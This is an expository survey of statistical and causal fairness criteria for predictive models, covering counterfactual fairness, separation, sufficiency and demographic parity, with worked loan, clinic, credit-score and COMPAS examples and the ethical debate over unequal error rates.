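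The counterfactual can also be unclear. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) imagine a Black defendant and ask what it would mean for him to be white. He might have been born to white parents, or his parents might have been born to white parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. They leave these questions open and write for readers willing to commit to a causal graph.

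### The independence depends on the graph

No one can check counterfactual fairness directly, because no one observes the same person in two groups. But a counterfactually fair score depends only on X*, so any independence between X* and the group also holds between the score and the group. Veitch and colleagues derive these independences from three graphs, in which S marks selection into the data.

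| Direction | Link between A and Y | Path from X* to A | A counterfactually fair score must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Confounding or selection | X* ← Y ↔ A, or X* ← Y → S ← A | Separation |
| Causal | Confounding | X* → Y ↔ A | Demographic parity |
| Causal | Selection | X* → Y → S ← A | Separation |

In the anticausal case, every path from X* to the group passes through Y, and holding Y fixed blocks it. In the causal case with confounding, two arrowheads meet at Y, so X* and the group are independent unless Y is held fixed. In the causal case with selection, selection holds S fixed, which opens the path between X* and the group, and holding Y fixed blocks it.

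The last case also requires the assumption that the association between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that among people in the same group, X* contains all the information the features carry about the outcome. Without this assumption, the group could also affect the outcome through other features. Two arrowheads would then meet at Y, and holding Y fixed would open a path.

Sufficiency is missing from the table because these graphs allow no common cause of X* and the group. The lender's graph, A ↔ X → Y, has such a common cause if the two-headed arrow stands for family wealth. The lender's score is then counterfactually fair, yet it violates both demographic parity and separation. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their method would discard more information than necessary.

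Counterfactual fairness is also connected to robustness. Suppose a new population has the same causal relations and overall base rate but different confounding or selection. In the anticausal case, the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest loss in the training data also has the lowest loss among such predictors in the new population. In the causal cases, this result requires the purely spurious assumption. With confounding, it also requires that the hidden factor's effect on the outcome adds to that of X* without interacting with it.

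Another predictor may still do better in every such population. Suppose the only feature is a symptom that all ill members of one group have and nobody else has. A counterfactually fair score must ignore the symptom and give everyone the base rate, although the symptom proves that a patient is ill.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory with BERT, a language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment, the model predicted a review's star rating, an anticausal task because the writer's opinion shapes the text. They assigned each review a random attribute, marked it by adding one of two nonsense endings to common words such as "the", and resampled the reviews so that the attribute was correlated with the rating. They then swapped the endings and counted how often the prediction changed. With a training penalty for violating separation, 1.4% of predictions changed, compared with 2.8%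 at best with a penalty for violating demographic parity. Strong versions of the demographic parity penalty also badly reduced accuracy.

In a second experiment, the attribute was the review's sentiment. The causal task was to predict whether readers would find a review helpful, and the anticausal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to swapped adjectives, but in the anticausal task, the demographic parity penalty made them more sensitive. In the causal task, an ordinary model trained on data where sentiment and outcome agreed 30% of the time did worse than chance when tested on data where they agreed 80% of the time.

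### Separation and stable risk

*Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) gives a narrower result that does not use counterfactuals. Its example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Both the disease and the patient's sex affect the image, but the disease affects it only through features X* that sex does not influence and that a model can recover from the image. Makar and D'Amour consider all populations with the same mechanisms and the same overall share of ill patients, however illness and sex are linked. A predictor has stable risk if its expected loss is the same in all of these populations.

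Separation guarantees stable risk. Let L(a, y) be the average loss among members of group a with outcome y. The total risk is

Σ_y P(Y = y) × [P(A = a | Y = y) L(a, y) + P(A = b | Y = y) L(b, y)].

If the link between illness and sex changes, only the weights inside the brackets change. Under separation, L(a, y) = L(b, y), so the weights make no difference.

In the clinic example, suppose the groups swap base rates, so that 20% of group a and 50% of group b are ill. The group-blind score satisfies separation, and its expected squared loss stays at 0.150. The group-aware score has a lower loss before the swap, 0.139, but its loss rises to 0.187 afterward.

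Makar and D'Amour also show that the best predictor with stable risk is E[Y | X*], where X* is the features that sex does not influence. This predictor is Bayes-optimal in the population where illness and sex are unrelated, and its risk is the same in the other populations, so no other predictor with stable risk can have lower risk. It satisfies separation because Y blocks the path from X* to sex. The optimal predictor for the training data generally violates separation here because it uses traces of sex in the image.

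Demographic parity conflicts with this predictor whenever base rates differ. A group's mean score is

E[R | A = a] = Σ_y E[R | Y = y] × P(Y = y | A = a),

so a group with more ill patients must have a higher mean score if the score is informative at all. In the original clinic example, 50% of group a and 32% of group b test positive. Equalizing those shares would require the test to treat equally ill patients differently.

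For their experiment, Makar and D'Amour selected 21,232 X-ray studies that showed either pneumonia or no abnormality. They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women, and 90% of those without it were men. In these data, 79% of the women had pneumonia, compared with 5% of the men. They then tested four neural networks on six populations, in which those two 90% figures ranged from 10% to 95%.

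- The **unconstrained network** did best on data like the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed.
- The **network with a demographic parity penalty** learned to use sex in the opposite direction. It came closer to demographic parity than the reweighted network, but its risk was less stable.
- The **network with a separation penalty** still relied on sex to some extent. The penalty compares men and women separately among ill and healthy patients, and a training batch of 64 images contained only about two men with pneumonia.
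- The **reweighted network** had the most stable risk and the smallest violations of separation. Its training weights made sex and pneumonia independent, with each man with pneumonia counting 6.6 times and each woman with pneumonia 0.38 times. The penalty then compared all men with all women.

The researchers created the skew themselves, so the experiment shows that the methods can remove a known shortcut but doesn't measure how often real data contain one. The theory also requires disease and group to affect the image separately. Makar and D'Amour give heart conditions as a case where this fails, because they look very different on children's and adults' electrocardiograms.

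### Three kinds of bias and three criteria

Anthis and Veitch extend this approach to sufficiency. They consider three ways a dataset can link group and outcome. Ỹ denotes the true outcome and Y the recorded one.

| Source of bias | Graph | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | X* → Ỹ → Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | X* → Y → S ← A | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | Y ← X* → S ← A | Sufficiency |

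Each graph also has an arrow from the group to the remaining features. The arrow between X* and the outcome may point either way.

In the measurement error case, suppose race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it. Two arrowheads meet at the recorded outcome, which blocks the path between race and X*. X* is therefore independent of race, and a score based on X* satisfies demographic parity.

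In an example of selection on the outcome, the data cover only people who had a laboratory test, and ill people and richer people are more likely to be tested. This selection links X* to wealth through illness, so holding illness fixed blocks the path.

Selection on the features occurs, for example, when a bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. The path from repayment to the group runs through X*, so repayment is independent of the group given X*.

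Anthis and Veitch describe each match as an equivalence, but the third claim is too strong. A constant score is counterfactually fair, yet it violates sufficiency if base rates differ between groups in the selected data. Under the graph, the best score computed from X* satisfies sufficiency, but other scores computed from X* may not.

The argument assumes that nothing in the graph causes group membership, that the association between group and outcome is purely spurious, and that no effects cancel exactly. The graphs also imply that the groups have the same true base rate, since without the bias no open path connects group and outcome. A score based on X* that is optimal in the unbiased population therefore satisfies demographic parity, separation and sufficiency in that population. The criteria conflict only in the biased data. These graphs do not apply if, for example, a disease is truly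 more common in one group.

Anthis and Veitch prove that for both kinds of selection, the best counterfactually fair predictor in the biased data is the best predictor of any kind in the unbiased population. The predictor carries over under selection on the features because P(Y | X*) is unchanged, and under selection on the outcome because P(X* | Y) is unchanged, though by Bayes' rule the second case also requires the overall base rate to stay the same. In the earlier case where three quarters of group b's ill patients never reached the clinic, the group-aware score after a positive test was 0.5 in that group instead of the true 0.8. The group-blind score is 0.71, closer but still too low, because the missing patients lower the overall base rate. There is no such theorem for measurement error, since the model learns from wrong outcomes.

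To build a counterfactually fair predictor, they average the group-aware scores:

f(X) = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] × P(A = a).

Unlike the weights P(A = a | X) in the group-blind optimal predictor, these are the same for everyone.

To test this predictor, they took the Adult income data, added a made-up group that affected the recorded race, and then introduced each bias in turn. The table shows the gap between groups on each criterion in the biased data and accuracy in the unbiased data.

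| Bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Sufficiency gap | Accuracy, averaged predictor | Accuracy, group-aware predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | <0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Selection on the features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

In each row, the gap is close to zero only for the matching criterion. The gains in accuracy are small, and dropping the group from the inputs achieved much of them, reaching 81.1% accuracy under measurement error and 86.5% under selection on the outcome. A model trained on the unbiased data reached 86.7% in the measurement error case, so averaging recovered only part of the accuracy lost to measurement error.

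### Why passing an independence test proves little

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that an auditor cannot infer counterfactual fairness from an independence in the data, even in the simplest case. Suppose a lender approves half the applicants in each group, so its decisions satisfy demographic parity. Every applicant might have received the same decision in the other group, or every applicant might have received the opposite one, with as many people gaining as losing. Both possibilities, and everything between them, fit the same data. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of independences limits how many people's decisions would change.

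Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes a similar point in reply to a 2023 paper that claimed the two criteria were equivalent. Suppose a lender scores applicants by how many standard deviations their income is above or below their group's average. If incomes are normally distributed, the scores satisfy demographic parity. They are counterfactually fair only if each applicant would have had the same relative position in the other group. Even an experiment could not establish this, because it would show each person in only one group.

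Anthis and Veitch avoid this problem by assuming faithfulness, but that assumption is doubtful for predictors that people design, as Kilbertus and colleagues noted. The independences are therefore more useful for rejecting counterfactual fairness than for confirming it. Makar and D'Amour's result does not have this problem, because separation and stable risk are both properties of distributions and do not describe what would happen to an individual.

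Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually fair score can use only variables that the group does not affect, even indirectly. If race or sex affects every recorded feature, as many researchers believe, only a constant score is counterfactually fair.

### Permitting some paths and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness can also forbid influences that some people consider legitimate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in the Berkeley example, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so Berkeley's overall admission gap counts as unfair. Someone who considers choice of department a legitimate influence needs a criterion that allows gender to affect admission through that choice.

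*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) separates three ways the group can be associated with a score: directly, indirectly through features it affects, and through variables that are merely correlated with it. A court or regulator decides which of these paths count as a "business necessity", a legal term for a justified basis of decision. The paths that count must have the same average effect on the score as on the real outcome, and the others must have no effect on the score.

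If every path is forbidden, this approach leads to demographic parity. If every path is permitted, it leads toward sufficiency, also called predictive parity. However, equal average effects do not guarantee sufficiency. In the earlier hiring example, half of each group had the qualification. If an employer swapped the group-aware scores of qualified and unqualified applicants within each group, the average effects would stay the same, but applicants with a score of 0.2 would get offers 60% of the time in group a and 40% in group b.

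Plečko and Bareinboim applied their method to COMPAS, supposing that a court permits differences due to age and sex but forbids direct effects of race and indirect effects through criminal history and the current charge. They estimated that being non-white directly raised the COMPAS prediction by 6 percentage points (margin of error 3 points) but had almost no direct effect on actual reoffending. The indirect effect was 7.7 points for the prediction and 5.1 for reoffending. COMPAS therefore failed on both forbidden paths. These estimates assume that the graph is right, with no hidden common causes beyond those it allows.

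Because the method compares only averages, Plečko and Bareinboim argue that a suitable predictor exists for any choice of permitted paths. A stricter version requires the score to reproduce a permitted effect at every value of the inputs. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, study this version for continuous attributes such as age. Suppose the direct path from A to Y is forbidden and the path from a feature W to Y is permitted. They prove that a suitable predictor exists if and only if

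∂²E[Y | W, A, other causes] / ∂W ∂A = 0,

which means that W and A do not interact in their effect on the expected outcome. A score that ignores A must respond to W in the same way whatever A is, so it can match the true effect of W only if that effect does not depend on A. Conversely, if the expected outcome is a sum g(W) + h(A), with any other causes held fixed, a lender can replace A with a constant.

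The same reasoning applies to differences between two groups. In the modified loan example, a steady income raises the repayment rate from 20% to 80% in group a but only from 20% to 60% in group b. No score that ignores the group can match both increases.

Removing only the direct effect can distort the permitted effects. In a simulation by Edström and colleagues, the outcome fell by 1 for each unit of the protected attribute and rose by 1 for each unit of two correlated features. When they penalized only the direct use of the attribute, the model's response to each of the other features dropped to about 0.5, because it used them as stand-ins for the attribute. A second penalty, for departing from the permitted effects, largely prevented this. In a simulation with interactions, reducing one kind of error increased the other.

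## What it costs to impose a criterion that the optimal predictor violates

If a predictor may use group membership, requiring sufficiency doesn't make its scores less accurate, because the optimal group-aware predictor satisfies sufficiency. Requiring separation usually does reduce accuracy, since that same predictor generally violates it. Requiring sufficiency can also lead to worse decisions once a lender or clinic turns the scores into a yes or no.

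### Group thresholds

Hardt and colleagues obtain equalized odds by adjusting an existing score. They call a decision "derived" if it depends only on the score and the group, possibly with some randomness. Finding the best derived decision takes three steps:

1. Draw each group's ROC curve.
2. Fill in the curve with straight lines between its points. A lender can reach any point on such a line by choosing at random between two cutoffs.
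3. Take the region that lies under every group's filled-in curve, and pick the point in it with the lowest expected loss.

The lender then reaches that point separately in each group. If the point is on the group's curve, one cutoff is enough. Otherwise the lender needs two cutoffs. It approves everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between at random with a fixed probability.

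In the loan example, approving everyone with a steady income gives a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80% in group a, and 8% and 57% in group b. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rates that both groups can reach are 15% and 61%. To reach them, the lender approves a random 76% of steady-income applicants in group a. In group b, it approves all steady-income applicants and 8% of the others.

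| Loan example | Approved in group a, with / without steady income | Approved in group b, with / without | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 71% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 75.7% |
| Equalized odds | 76% / 0% | 100% / 8% | 74.5% |

Equal opportunity is cheaper because it requires only equal true positive rates. When scores are continuous, it also needs no coin, just one cutoff per group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give these cutoffs explicitly for the case where both mistakes cost the same. If group a has the higher true positive rate at a common cutoff of 1/2, the new cutoffs are

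t_a = 1 / (2 − λ / P(Y = 1, A = a)) and t_b = 1 / (2 + λ / P(Y = 1, A = b)).

The number λ is the weight placed on the gap between the groups' true positive rates. Approving a person who repays with probability p changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2p and raises the group's true positive rate in proportion to p / P(Y = 1, A = a). In group a, which has the higher rate, the lender approves only if the reduction in mistakes, 2p − 1, exceeds λp / P(Y = 1, A = a), and solving for p gives the cutoff t_a. The lender searches for the λ that closes the gap. In the loan example it is 0.1875, which puts the cutoffs at 0.8 and 0.33. Steady-income applicants score exactly 0.8, so the lender has to choose among them at random.

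### Why the unconstrained score is a good starting point

Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender does not need to train its model with the fairness constraint from the start if the score is the group-aware optimal one. They begin with any decision rule f(X, A). For an applicant with score r in group a, they replace the applicant's features with the features X′ of a random person with the same score and group, then apply f.

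The new rule uses only the score and the group. Because the score equals the true probability of repayment, the outcome is independent of the features given the score and the group. The new decision therefore has the same joint distribution with the outcome and the group as the old one, so its expected loss and error rates are the same. The argument applies to every criterion that depends only on that joint distribution, including sufficiency and demographic parity.

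A nearly optimal score can produce an equalized-odds decision nearly as good as one based on the optimal score. Let d be the largest difference, over all groups, outcomes and cutoffs, between the share of people above the cutoff under the actual score and the share under the optimal one. If no mistake carries a loss greater than 1, the best equalized-odds decision derived from the actual score has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above that of the best possible equalized-odds decision. This bound covers only the extra loss from using an imperfect score, and the constraint itself can still add a large loss.

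### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues measured that cost on their sample of American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from a loan only if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated the best lending rule under several constraints.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
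| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The maximum comes from a separate cutoff for each race, set at the score where 82% of that group's members do not default. These figures illustrate relative costs but are a poor guide to what a real lender would lose, because the study counted people who defaulted on at least one account. At the usual cutoff of 620, 18% of people did so, but only about 2% would default on a given new loan.

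Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it requires all groups to share one pair of error rates. That pair must lie under every group's ROC curve, so the lowest curve at each point sets the limit. The scores are more accurate for white people, and equal opportunity still lets the lender use that accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default, but equalized odds requires it to approve them as often as it approves defaulters in the other groups.

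Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this. The lender pays for its own inaccurate predictions, so it has a reason to collect better data on the groups it predicts badly.

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) found a similar pattern in data on incomes and reoffending. They measured a decision's usefulness within a group by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Across three datasets, each split at random ten times, imposing exact separation reduced usefulness only for the easier-to-predict group.

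This need not happen when the ROC curves cross. In the loan example, the measure falls from 0.60 to 0.45 in group a, but it also falls from 0.49 to 0.45 in group b, whose members are harder to tell apart. Group b's best point has a false positive rate of 8%, and at that rate group a can reach a true positive rate of only 31%.

Equalizing error rates lowers accuracy and also changes how often a positive decision is correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to match the first group's, at 26.9%. Overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%, while precision in the second group falls further, from 68.5% to 53.9%.

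### How the cost depends on the causal structure

Under label shift, a predictor required to satisfy separation loses exactly what it would have gained from knowing the group. The group-blind optimal score already satisfies separation, and Xu (2026) proves in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* that no other predictor satisfying separation can do better, as long as every outcome occurs in every group.

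The proof takes a predictor f(X, A) that satisfies separation and replaces it with f(X, a), which treats everyone as a member of group a. The two predictors are equal in group a. Among people with a given outcome, f(X, A) has the same distribution in every group because it satisfies separation. So does f(X, a), because under label shift the features are independent of the group given the outcome. The two predictors therefore have the same distribution given the outcome, so f(X, a) is as informative about the outcome as f(X, A) without using the group.

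In the clinic example, requiring separation raises expected squared loss from 0.139 to 0.150. If the clinic only has to decide whom to treat, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, requiring separation does not make its decisions worse. Treating all patients who test positive, and only those, is right for 80% of patients in each group, and no rule that uses the group does better.

Under covariate shift, the group adds nothing to the prediction, but imposing separation can still reduce accuracy substantially. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* repeats a rule from earlier research that a fairness constraint reduces accuracy only slightly when the group adds little information beyond the features. The loan example is an exception, because the group adds no information beyond income, yet equalized odds reduces correct decisions from 80% to 74.5%.

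It also requires the lender to treat people with identical features differently. Applicants with a steady income are equally likely to repay in both groups, but they are certain to get a loan in group b and have a 76% chance in group a. Hardt and colleagues compare such adjustments to affirmative action. They argue that an uncertain score is more strongly tied to the group than repayment is, and that the adjustment compensates for this.

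The law may forbid setting a different cutoff for each group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, among other grounds, so a lender with a separate cutoff for each race would run a serious legal risk, even if its aim was to equalize error rates.

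The effect of a ban on using group membership also depends on the causal structure. Under label shift, the ban does not prevent separation, because a group-blind score satisfies it. In the loan example, however, a lender that sees only income can equalize the error rates only by giving applicants with and without a steady income the same chance of a loan. Its most accurate option is then to reject everyone, which is correct 57.5% of the time.

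### The frontier between separation and utility

A lender can enforce separation partially. Xu maps the options between full separation and none with mutual information, I(U; V), which measures how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about V and is zero exactly when the two are independent. A predictor's utility is I(R; Y), and its violation of separation is I(R; A | Y), the information the score carries about the group among people with the same outcome. The frontier is the highest utility available at each level of violation.

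Xu proves that the frontier is concave if a predictor may randomize openly. Suppose a lender flips a coin to decide which of two models scores an applicant, and everyone can see the result. The violation and the utility are then averages of the two models' values, weighted by the coin's odds, so the lender can reach every point on the straight line between them. Each further unit of reduction in the violation therefore loses at least as much utility as the one before. A developer can use the slope between a model that uses the group and a more separated one that doesn't to estimate the minimum utility lost per unit of any further reduction.

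In Xu's experiments, the shape of the tradeoff between utility and violation varied between datasets. On records of 45,000 bank customers, utility fell steeply as the violation approached zero, so tolerating a very small violation recovered nearly all of the utility. On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the decline was gradual.

However, a small violation on this scale can correspond to a large difference between groups. In the loan example, the 23-percentage-point gap between the two groups' repayers is a violation of only 0.032 bits.

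### Meeting both criteria approximately

In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett measure the deviation from separation as I(R; A | Y), as in Xu's work, and the deviation from sufficiency as I(Y; A | R). They ask how small the deviation from sufficiency can be for a given deviation from separation when the score depends only on the features.

If Y ⊥ A | X, as under covariate shift, the answer is a convex curve that falls until it reaches zero. One end is a constant score, which has no deviation from separation. The other end is a score that preserves all the information in the features, which has no deviation from sufficiency. In the loan example these ends are:

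| Score | Deviation from separation | Deviation from sufficiency | Information about repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 0.017 bits | 0 |
| Score based on income | 0.032 bits | 0 | 0.262 bits |

A lender could score a random half of its applicants by income and give the other half a uniform score. That would halve both deviations, but also the information about repayment. Because the curve is convex, other scores may achieve smaller deviations than this mixture. Benger and Ligett suggest that a small loss of calibration may bring a relatively large improvement in separation. They also prove that tightening the limit on the deviation from separation never improves the best attainable performance. Since both deviations are averages, a small group can fare badly without affecting them much.

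If the features do not contain everything that the group reveals about the outcome, sufficiency may be out of reach altogether. Expanding I(A; R, Y) in two ways gives

deviation from sufficiency = deviation from separation + I(A; Y) − I(A; R).

A score computed from the features cannot carry more information about the group than the features do, so sufficiency is impossible whenever I(A; X) is less than I(A; Y). In the clinic example, the illness carries 0.073 bits of information about the group and the test result carries 0.024. Every group-blind score therefore deviates from sufficiency by at least 0.049 bits. A rule against using the group does not interfere with separation in this example, but it does rule out sufficiency.

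### Optimal decisions under sufficiency

Even when a lender's scores are perfectly calibrated, applying a single cutoff usually produces decisions that violate sufficiency. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett show how to find the most accurate decision rule that satisfies it. Sufficiency requires the rule's precision, p, and the share of rejected people who have the outcome, q, to each be equal across groups.

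Within a group with base rate π, the two are linked by

π = μp + (1 − μ)q,

where μ is the share of the group that the rule selects. For a given μ, selecting people from the highest score downwards makes p as large and q as small as possible. Adding randomness moves both towards π. The method has four steps:

1. For each group, trace the best pairs (p, q) as μ goes from 0 to 1. These form the edge of the region that the group can reach.
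2. Overlay the regions and keep the part that all groups can reach.
3. Follow the edge of this overlap and find the point with the lowest expected loss. The edge consists of a finite number of simple curves, and on each one this means checking the endpoints and the solutions of a quadratic equation.
4. In each group, compute μ = (π − q) / (p − q). Use the top-down rule for some people and a coin that selects with probability μ for the rest, in the proportion that gives the chosen pair.

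Accuracy fell only slightly on two datasets. For credit scores of black and white Americans, the unconstrained decision was right 88.2% of the time, but 91% of selected white people did not default, compared with 79% of selected black people. The new rule made this share 91% in both groups and lowered accuracy to 86.8%. For incomes in California, with groups defined by sex, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. Differences of about half a percentage point remained between these groups because the researchers had to estimate the calibrated scores from data.

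The method equalizes the groups partly by making worse use of one group's scores. In the credit data, the chosen point was on the edge of the region for black people but inside it for white people. No cutoff alone could produce that point for white people, so the rule had to select some of them at random ahead of others with higher scores. The same happened with COMPAS, where the rule selected black defendants with scores of 5 or more but selected white defendants partly at random.

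The method can also search for the decision that comes closest to separation while satisfying sufficiency. Benger and Ligett report that this decision is often about as accurate as the most accurate one.

Sometimes the regions do not overlap, and Benger and Ligett warn that this becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. In the clinic example, they fail to overlap with only two groups. More than 50% of the people selected by any informative rule in group a must be ill, while in group b even patients who test positive have only a 50% chance of illness. A decision rule can then satisfy sufficiency only by making the same decision for everyone in at least one group. The most accurate such rule treats patients in group a who test positive and nobody in group b. It is right for 80% of patients, as accurate as any rule the clinic could use, but it leaves every ill patient in group b untreated.

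## Whether fairness requires either criterion

Equalized odds makes the lender turn away some applicants who are likely to repay, and sufficiency for decisions can leave every ill patient in one of the clinic's groups untreated. Whether these harms are acceptable depends on whether fairness requires the criterion that causes them, and philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree about that.

### Equal claims and unequal errors

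The argument for separation focuses on the people harmed by mistakes. Applicants who would repay have an equal claim to a loan, whatever their group. A lender can't satisfy all these claims, because it doesn't know exactly who will repay. But if it mistakenly rejects repayers more often in group b, repayers in that group bear more than their share of the harm caused by its uncertainty. Fairness therefore requires that repayers in every group have the same chance of being rejected.

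One could argue that people with the same outcome don't always have the same claim. Two loan applicants may both repay even though only one has a steady income and nobody could have known that the other would repay. A lender that goes by the evidence will treat them differently even if they belong to the same group. The reply is that the lender should bear the burden of uncertainty because it chooses what to measure and the applicant doesn't. Hardt and colleagues take this view, which underlies their point about the incentive to collect better data.

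Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) dispute the point about incentives in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They trained a model on the Broward County data to predict arrests for violent crime. A randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants. So the model was about equally informative for both groups, yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

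A developer could even lower that rate by discarding information. Corbett-Davies and Goel gave low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score, which moved many of them below the cutoff. The false positive rates became equal once the 76% had fallen to 57%, little better than chance. But averaging the scores also puts more Black defendants who go on to reoffend below the cutoff, so it would help much less if the developer had to equalize both false positive and false negative rates.

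### Infra-marginality

The premise that unequal error rates reveal unequal treatment faces a more general objection. Suppose police officers search every driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. Some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying it and the rest have a 1% chance. For Black drivers, the figures are 50% and 1%. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers, although the officers apply the same standard to everyone (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016, *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*).

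Their example concerns precision, so it counts directly against predictive parity. It extends to error rates if we add that 20% of each group is in the higher-risk category. Officers then search 20% of each group, but 11% of innocent Black drivers and 6% of innocent white drivers.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Decisions about people at the margin, close to the cutoff, show what standard a decision-maker applies. Error rates and precision also depend on people further from the cutoff, and therefore on how risk is distributed within each group.

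The same statistics can fit discrimination against either group. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while they search 64% of blue drivers and find it in 44%. These figures could arise if officers searched red drivers whose risk of carrying contraband was above 30% and blue drivers whose risk was above 35%, which discriminates against red drivers. They could also arise if the cutoff for blue drivers were 25%, which discriminates against blue drivers. The researchers analysed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and concluded that infra-marginality can make comparisons of search success misleading in practice.

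A defender of separation can reply that the distribution of risk may itself result from unfair treatment. For example, Simoiu and colleagues describe how innocent members of a minority who expect discrimination may act as nervously as guilty people do, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Past discrimination could then keep raising the number of mistaken searches even if everyone faced the same cutoff.

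Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that equalizing error rates can harm both groups. In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cutoff should be a 25% risk. The best way to equalize false positive rates would then be to set cutoffs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper reverses these two figures, but that would widen the gap in false positive rates and contradict its own discussion.) Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it. Since victims usually know their attackers, much of the resulting violence would fall on Black communities.

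The legal scholar Deborah Hellman rejects this way of counting harms and benefits. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she replies to a similar argument by Aziz Huq, who would judge an algorithm by its effects on a minority as a whole, including potential victims of crime. She argues that the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people whom the algorithm scores, so safer streets for other Black people don't settle whether the tool is fair to a Black defendant.

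Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of the 2018 paper, extend the objection to many other formal criteria. They prove that if a college values both academic preparation and a diverse student body, common fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that is worse than some available alternative, however the college weighs the two goals. They recommend choosing policies by their consequences. The question matters in practice, since a 2019 Idaho bill that they cite would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools, though it did not pass.

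In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) also wants to judge algorithms by their effects on people's welfare, but he objects to standards based on the decision-maker's interests. He argues that most definitions of bias amount to a departure from profit maximization. This criticism applies to a common cutoff when a lender sets it at the point where a loan stops being profitable.

### Unequal errors as evidence

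Hellman defends a weaker claim than the argument for separation needs, because she compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. Separation guarantees that this ratio is equal across groups, but it can also be equal when separation fails. Her example is an imaginary medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

| Hellman's example | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
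| Sick | 66% | 38% |
| Sick, among those who test positive | 75% | 76% |
| Healthy, among those who test negative | 70% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

The test result means nearly the same thing for both groups, but most of the errors are false positives among Greens and false negatives among Blues. The same table could describe a parole tool. Hellman observes that a legal standard can be stated as a required level of confidence or as a balance between errors, as in Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Juries would plainly be discriminating if they required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black ones. She argues that striking a different balance between errors for each race would also be discrimination.

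She concedes, however, that error rates do not show what balance a decision-maker has struck. Blackstone's ratio applies to people against whom the evidence is equally strong, but error rates include everyone. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair court would release far more than ten for every conviction. Hellman therefore concludes that unequal ratios, though not unfair in themselves, are a reason to suspect unfairness and to check whether the data are wrong or reflect earlier injustice.

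Error rates can mislead even as evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging many Black people with minor drug offences. These defendants pose little risk of violence, so courts release them before trial. The total number of peaceful Black defendants rises while the number detained stays the same, so their false positive rate falls. Yet the justice system now treats Black people more harshly.

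### Scores that mean the same thing

The argument for sufficiency is that fairness requires a score to be equally good evidence in every group, because someone has to use it. With the clinic's group-blind score, a doctor must either misjudge patients in both groups or read the same score differently depending on the patient's group.

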